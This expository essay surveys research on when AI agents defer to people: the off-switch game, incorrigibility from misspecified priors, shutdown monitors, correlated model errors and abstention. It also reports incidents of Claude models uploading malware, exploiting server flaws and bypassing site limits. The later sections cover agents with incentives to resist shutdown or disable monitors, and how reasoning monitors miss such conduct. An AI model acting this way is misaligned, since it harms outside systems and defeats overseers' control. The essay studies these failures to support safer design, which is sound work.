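Most agents that call on a mentor do so because their designers gave them a rule for asking. Some researchers would prefer an agent that works out for itself that asking is worthwhile because it is unsure what people want. Such an agent's reason to defer depends on its prior over people's preferences, so an error in that prior can remove the reason.

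### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot considering an action that has value U to a person. The robot wants to maximise that value but doesn't know what U is, while the person does. The robot has three options:

1. It can act at once, which yields U.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

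A perfectly rational person allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is higher. Without the person, the best the robot can expect is the higher of E[U], its expected value for acting, and 0. The value of deferring is the difference:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as high as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

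Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. Acting at once is worth 9.9 − 1, or 8.9. If the robot waits, the person blocks the action in the bad case, so waiting is worth 9.9. The gain from waiting is 1.0, the average harm the person prevents.

If the robot's prior gives the bad case zero probability, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so the robot will act if asking has any downside, such as taking a few seconds of the person's time. A probability that is too low but above zero can have the same effect. Suppose asking reduces the value by 0.5 and the robot puts the bad case at 0.001. It expects asking to prevent only 0.1 of harm, so it acts. If the true probability is 0.01, the person is 0.5 worse off on average than if the robot had asked. A perfectly rational person would prevent the harm if the robot waited, even if its prior were wrong, but the robot uses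 that prior to decide whether to wait.

A prior that rules nothing out can still leave an agent almost no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, which gives some probability to every range of values. If the mean is 10, the gain from deferring to a rational person is 0.83 with a standard deviation of 10, but about one ten-millionth with a standard deviation of 2.

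### People who make mistakes

A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake, but a less certain robot will tolerate some mistakes. The table uses the same action and assumes that the person gives the wrong answer equally often in good and bad cases.

| Robot's probability for the bad case | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect person | Error rate above which the robot acts |
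|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 9.2% |
| 0.001 | 9.89 | 9.99 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that underestimates the danger tenfold will ignore a person who is wrong 2 per cent of the time, even though it should ask.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot called Rob can book a hotel for Alice. Under Rob's prior, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answers are always right. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, Rob books without asking.

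Neth points out that deferring differs from learning because a robot that defers has to accept the answer. If Rob could hear Alice's answer before deciding, listening would do no harm, but with an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would book even after a "no". The game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, but Neth argues that specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

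An agent's refusal to defer doesn't prove that its prior is wrong, because refusing can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that a robot may also do better by acting alone when it knows something that a perfectly rational person doesn't. In their example, an assistant can see whether a file-deletion program suits old or new computers, but only the user knows which kind of computer they have. Always asking is worth 1 on average. Running the program for old computers without asking, and asking only about the one for new computers, is worth 1.75, because the program for old computers does little damage on the wrong computer.

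Designers could make a robot less certain, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines whether they could choose priors that favour deferring. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### An error in the reward model

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals from their behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot's uncertainty is about the wrong thing. In the paper's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

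One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus. It believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both better than 1. The robot is still unsure about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, so it carries on even if the person tells it to shut down.

In 5 per cent of all games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so its choice causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no game can earn more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the person gives. The theorems about deference don't apply, because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. The true reward function isn't among this robot's hypotheses, so Bayes' rule can't give it any weight.

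### Detecting a missing feature

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) defend some disobedience by robots. If a person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot that infers what the person wants can do better than one that follows every order, provided its model of the person is right.

Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots the wrong model of a person's preferences. Those preferences depended on several features of each action, and the robot estimated how much each feature mattered. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they should have been, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models left out relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had followed every order. The researchers conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

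They also propose a test that a robot can run on itself. Suppose a warehouse robot scores routes only on speed and energy saving. Route A scores 1 on both, B scores 0 on both, and C scores −1 on both. The person orders B. If the total score is a weighted sum of the two features, no weights make B better than both A and C. Either the person made a mistake or they care about something the robot doesn't measure, such as people standing on route A.

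The test relies on a robot that uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the person's orders most probable. Such a robot will follow a first order if any weights would make that order the best choice. The test has three steps:

1. The robot obeys every order for a fixed period, which was ten orders in the experiment.
2. It treats each of those orders as if it were the first, and checks whether it would have followed it.
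3. If the share it would have followed is well below 1, it keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement.

In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with the test than without it, and robots with the right features did equally well either way.

Carey describes an error that the test misses. Suppose a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and the robot always performs the bad one when it acts for itself. The person orders the good action every time. The robot predicts these orders perfectly, passes the test, and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order.

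### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of the debate. In its example, an AI begins with three possible goals and thinks people know which is right. When the AI pursues the first, people move towards the off switch, so it rules that goal out and gives the other two equal weight.

Suppose an AI would achieve 100 by pursuing the right goal, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 50 by splitting its effort between them, while people would achieve 60 without it. If the AI could only guess, compromise or shut down, it would accept being shut down. But if it can also avoid shutdown, study people to learn which goal is right, and then pursue that goal, it will resist, because this option is worth nearly 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves this option out, since the robot can learn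 only from the person's decision.

An AI has a reason to shut down only if it thinks that people's actions depend on the right goal, and in that case it can learn about the goal by watching them. If a designer made the AI believe that it couldn't learn any more from people's behaviour, it would have no reason to defer to them. It would act on the average of its possible goals, as if that average were a fixed goal.

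Some defenders of the approach reply that the AI's refusal harms people only if its prior is wrong. If the right goal is one of the three and the AI learns it, people get nearly 100 instead of 60 and have little reason to object. If the right goal is a fourth one that the prior omits, the AI may still expect to achieve 100 while producing nothing that people value. These defenders seem right that the real problem is a misspecified prior, but the AI would then refuse to be switched off when people most need the switch. Other defenders think the AI may take a long time to finish learning, and people could improve its model of human values in the meantime.

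*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten post, reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors. Russell argued that a method for learning human values is real progress, comparing it to a square-root algorithm, which is easier to write down than the root of a trillion-digit number is to guess. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct method would probably be much simpler than a full list of human values, but said a flawed one would still produce an AI that resists shutdown. Russell also argued that an AI that starts with a weak prior and gradually learns would let people switch it off.

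### A monitor outside the agent's beliefs

An outside program could record the warehouse robot's forecasts, run the ratio test, and stop the robot if the ratio reached 100, however confident the robot was. Carey recommends a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for engineers to verify, and that works even if the robot's prior, reward model or list of actions is wrong. In Carey's game, requiring the robot to obey the shutdown order raises the person's average result from below zero to 0.9, because the person orders the safe action and shuts down any robot that doesn't take it.

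The robot may then try to keep the alarm from sounding. Suppose it values continuing at 10 and being stopped at 0. If its mixture is right, the ratio has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, so the robot would give up at most 0.1 to disable the monitor. Once the ratio has reached 50, the chance of an alarm can be as high as 50 per cent by the same theorem, and the robot might give up as much as 5. Its incentive to interfere can therefore grow as evidence against its prior accumulates. It might also avoid the alarm without touching the monitor, by choosing only actions whose results it predicts well.

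Carey tried to remove this incentive by rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward only matches what the robot would have received by continuing, the robot won't avoid the button when doing so has a slight disadvantage, but it will when doing so has a slight benefit, such as letting it reuse the button's parts.

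*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving safety rewards strict priority over the task reward, so that no gain on the task could justify disabling the switch. The agent would still have to recognise which actions disable the switch, and the robot that confused two actions shows how that can fail. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent that cares about people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to evading their orders. Carey's faulty robot is a counterexample of sorts, because it tries to serve the person but misunderstands what they value.

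### When doing nothing causes harm

In the off-switch game, switching off has a value of 0 and waiting carries no penalty. If switching off had a value of −20 in the first example, waiting for a perfect answer would be worth 9.7 and acting 8.9, so acting would be better if the delay reduced the value of waiting by more than 0.8.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how driverless taxis can do harm by stopping. Waymo describes the event in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that Saturday, and so many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog formed. Some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had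 to swerve around them. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another.

One car that stops briefly on a quiet street to ask for confirmation may do no harm. But the power cut made many cars ask at once, so each waited longer in already overwhelmed traffic. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Parking at the kerb and stopping in a junction are both ways of doing nothing, but they affect traffic very differently. An agent choosing between them has to predict those effects, and a wrong prior can make that prediction wrong too.

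## Do these warnings work in trained systems?

Most of the designs that defer, refuse or plan for the worst need an explicit list of models with a weight for each. A trained neural network has no such list, so engineers use substitutes. They can train several networks on the same task, ask several language models the same question, or show part of the evidence to a second copy of the same model. None of these substitutes is guaranteed to be right, so only experiments can show how good their warnings are.

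### Robots that hand over control

A robot that learns by watching an expert sees few of the situations that its own mistakes would lead to. DAgger, a training method from 2011, lets the robot act some of the time, adds what the expert would have done to the training data, and retrains the robot. But the robot may steer into danger while it is acting. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the robot act only if its action is close to the expert's and several networks trained on the same data roughly agree about what to do.

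The variance of the networks' proposed actions measures how much they disagree. If five networks propose steering angles of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they propose −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, the average is still 10 but the variance is 200. With a threshold of 4, the novice would steer in the first case and the expert in the second.

In one simulation, ten networks learned to balance a pendulum upright. When the novice could act whenever the networks agreed, it acted mostly in situations close to those in its training record, but when it could act whenever its action matched the expert's, it also acted in scattered and often dangerous situations where the two happened to coincide. In another simulation, five networks learned to make a two-legged figure run. For the same loss in the joint running score of novice and expert, the agreement rule trained a better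 novice than the matching rule. Applying both rules protected the joint score best. This experiment measured running scores and did not strictly define an accident.

Menda and colleagues assume that unfamiliar situations are the risky ones. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when the expert often has to pass close to danger. They also give no method for choosing the thresholds. Their setup meets one assumption of the deferral theorems, since a competent expert is available at every step. But the networks have no posterior weights, and nothing ensures that any of them is right. Robotics researchers still use the method for comparison, as in *CubeDAgger* (2025).

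### When language models share their mistakes

An agent built on a language model can look for disagreement by putting the same question to several models, but this misses an error that they all make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, the average pair did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

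In the first comparison, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, or roughly 3,000. They gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of these.

Shared mistakes make a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose five models are each wrong on 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, at least three of them are wrong on 0.86 per cent of questions. Now suppose that half of each model's errors have a common cause, such as a false claim repeated throughout their training data, which makes all five wrong on the same 5 per cent of questions. On the remaining questions, each errs independently 5.3 per cent of the time, so each is still wrong on 10 per cent overall. The majority is now wrong on 5.1 per cent of questions, six times as many as before, and adding more models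 can't bring this below 5 per cent.

In general, if n equally accurate models have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent models. The correlation in this example is about 0.47, so five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 2.1.

The same problem affects an agent that asks a person for help when models disagree. Suppose it follows one model's answer unless a second model answers differently, in which case it asks. Suppose also that each question has four options and each model is wrong on 20 per cent of questions. In the last column of the table, both are wrong on 12 per cent of questions, and they then agree as often as the average pair in the study.

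| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| First right, second wrong: needless question | 16% | 8% |
| First wrong, second right: error caught | 16% | 8% |
| Both wrong, different answers: error caught | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, same answer: error missed | 1.3% | 7.2% |

When errors are independent, the agent catches 93 per cent of its mistakes and needlessly asks people to check 20 per cent of its correct answers. When errors are shared, it catches only 64 per cent of its mistakes but asks needlessly half as often. An engineer who tracked only how often the agent interrupted people might think it worked better with shared errors.

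Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. In the first comparison, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about two percentage points more often than similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, with expected agreement rising by about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overrated the less accurate ones, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers.

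The cautious imitator's guarantees assume that one of its models is true. A group of language models doesn't meet that assumption on the questions they all get wrong.

### Declining to answer

A model can also give a warning by declining to answer, such as when someone asks how long a train journey will take without giving the train's speed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets that included false premises, missing details and questions nobody can answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by an average of 24 per cent, even in mathematics and science, where that training is supposed to help most. These figures describe models from mid-2025, not those in use at the end of 2026.

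Models may fail to abstain even when they detect a reason to. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but often didn't decline to answer the unsolvable ones. A KWIK learner is built to abstain whenever it finds a disagreement, whereas a language model has to be trained to decline when it detects a problem. Training that mainly rewards finished answers could weaken that tendency.

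A model could also get a perfect abstention rate by refusing every question, so testers need to measure how many good questions it refuses.

### The Martingale Score

An agent with only one model can let it reason for longer before acting. This is a useful check only if the reasoning can change the model's answer, which can be tested without knowing the right answers.

A rational reasoner can expect its confidence to change, but it can't expect it to rise or fall on average. If it expected a rise, it should already be more confident. The warehouse robot, for example, gave the damaged-chute model a weight of 0.3 after the first breakage. If the next parcel breaks, which the robot considers 54 per cent likely, the weight rises to 0.5. If the parcel arrives intact, the weight falls to 0.065. The probability-weighted average of these two values is 0.3, the same as the current weight.

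He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply this to language models. They record a model's belief b at the start of its reasoning and the change Δb by the end, over many questions, and fit the line

Δb = M · b + c

where c is a constant. The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. Suppose a model starts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions and ends at 0.14, 0.5 and 0.86. The changes are −0.06, 0 and +0.06, so M is 0.2. The model has moved further in whichever direction it was already leaning. If its changes had nothing to do with where it started, M would be close to zero.

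The experiment used six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They forecast events, discussed disputed opinions from an online forum and judged whether a conference should accept a research paper. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated the confidence it expressed at each stage. These estimates correlated with those of two human raters at 0.88 and 0.72.

When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for disputed opinions. These scores are for a single step of reasoning. If a slope of 0.1 applied at every step and 0.5 were the neutral point, a belief of 0.7 would grow to about 0.82 in five steps without any new evidence.

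Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Across all tasks, the average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. Having a model debate a copy of itself looked more promising for forecasts, where none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. But the debate scores were noisier, and several on the other two tasks were clearly positive.

Higher Martingale Scores went with worse forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50 per cent. With step-by-step reasoning, forecasters with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than this baseline, while those with a score of 0.04 did worse. The paper-review task showed no such link, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

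A positive score doesn't always mean that a model is ignoring evidence. The rule that belief changes should be unpredictable holds under the reasoner's own beliefs, so a reasoner that starts out too cautious can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still tend to move in the direction it was leaning. Such shifts would normally improve its forecasts, but the high scorers here forecast worse. A score of zero can also mislead, because a model that never changed its mind would score zero. Since the score averages over many questions, it can show that a model's reasoning is generally unreliable, but not which action to stop.

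The guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. These results suggest that language models often don't, so a designer can't treat a model's confidence after long reasoning as a posterior.

### An agent that explained away the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an analysis of a much more serious case. It had told several models that they were doing security exercises in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating that everything was simulated.

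Researchers later showed each piece of evidence from that run, by itself, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised that the evidence was real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72 per cent of the time and otherwise didn't consider whether it was real.

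The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the researchers asked the copies directly but counted only what the original model had written unprompted. The original also had a good reason to expect a simulation, because its instructions described one. Still, ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable on a real network as in a simulation, would raise a one-in-a-thousand prior that the network was real to about even odds.

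Disagreement between a running agent and fresh copies of it could therefore serve as an alarm. Anthropic measured the disagreement only after the event, so it didn't stop anything. A designer who wanted the alarm to interrupt the agent would first need to know how often fresh copies mistake a convincing simulation for a real situation, because each mistake would interrupt a harmless exercise.

The model didn't reliably act on its doubts. Anthropic replayed the run, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers soon after it had decided on the upload, but in almost none by the time it published the software. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only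 7 per cent of the time.

In another test, the researchers edited the record just before the model committed to the upload. When the edits gave stronger signs of a real network, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs, as it had before. When the record explicitly stated that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model stopped using its original route, but in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

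Reminders worked better when they were recent. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when a message restating the limits of the task was the last thing it had read, and 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the message.

A monitor that read the model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the incident, because it would have wrongly concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

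An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a different way. According to SecurityWeek, it repeatedly tried to abandon its task after realising it couldn't reach its target, but it had no way to end the exercise and went on to break into outside systems. The theorems about deferral assume that a mentor answers when the agent asks, but nobody was there to take over from this model.

### Working around a restriction

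Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases on real websites. Claude models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms they shouldn't have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

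Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, in which Claude looked for a way past an obstacle when it couldn't do a task as set. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, where an agent should ask or abstain. For example, when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, a sign that its plan had failed, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to complete its calculations.

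In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. It was apparently willing to stop, but its model of the website was wrong, so it didn't know it had reached the final step. A rule to halt before an irreversible step only works if the agent recognises that step.

These are individual cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. Anthropic responded mainly with limits that don't depend on the model's own doubts. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and added measures that detect and block this behaviour. In tests on the reported cases, those measures blocked every one, although known cases are easier to catch than new ones. Anthropic is also fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around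 restrictions.

### A Bayesian controller

If language models don't update like Bayesian reasoners, a separate program could do the updating for them. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for systems that combine several models and tools. The models stay as they are, and a controller above them keeps a probability for each possible state of the task, updates it as reports come in, and decides whether to consult another tool, act, stop or call a person. The paper sketches how this might work but doesn't give complete algorithms.

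In one of the paper's examples, the controller has to decide whether a piece of code will pass all its tests. Suppose it puts the chance at 0.7. Releasing faulty code costs 100, so releasing it now has an expected cost of 30. Asking a person costs 12. An automatic checker costs 1, and it approves 90 per cent of good code and 20 per cent of faulty code. If the checker approves the code, the chance that it is good rises to 0.91 and releasing it has an expected cost of 8.7, so the controller releases it. If the checker rejects the code, the chance falls to 0.23 and the controller asks the person. The expected cost of this plan, including the checker, is 10.7, compared with 12 for asking the person straight away.

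The controller meets the realizability assumption in a limited sense, because the code either passes or it doesn't. But it also relies on an estimate of how often the checker is wrong, and that estimate may be wrong too. Papamarkou and colleagues name this as a key limitation, along with the danger that repeated reports share the same errors. Suppose a second checker also approves the code. If the two checkers err independently, the chance that the code is faulty falls from 8.7 to 2.1 per cent. If the second always gives the same result as the first, the chance doesn't change, and a controller that assumes independence underestimates the risk by a factor of four.

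To guard against this, they suggest recalibrating the controller against measured outcomes, giving less weight to reports that may depend on one another, and having the controller abstain or call a person when its confidence rests on fragile evidence. They accept that simple written instructions to the models work well for short, low-stakes tasks, where people can easily correct mistakes. They expect the controller to be most useful in long tasks with many tools, where doubts accumulate and reports overlap, but in those tasks it is also hardest to estimate how far the reports depend on one another.
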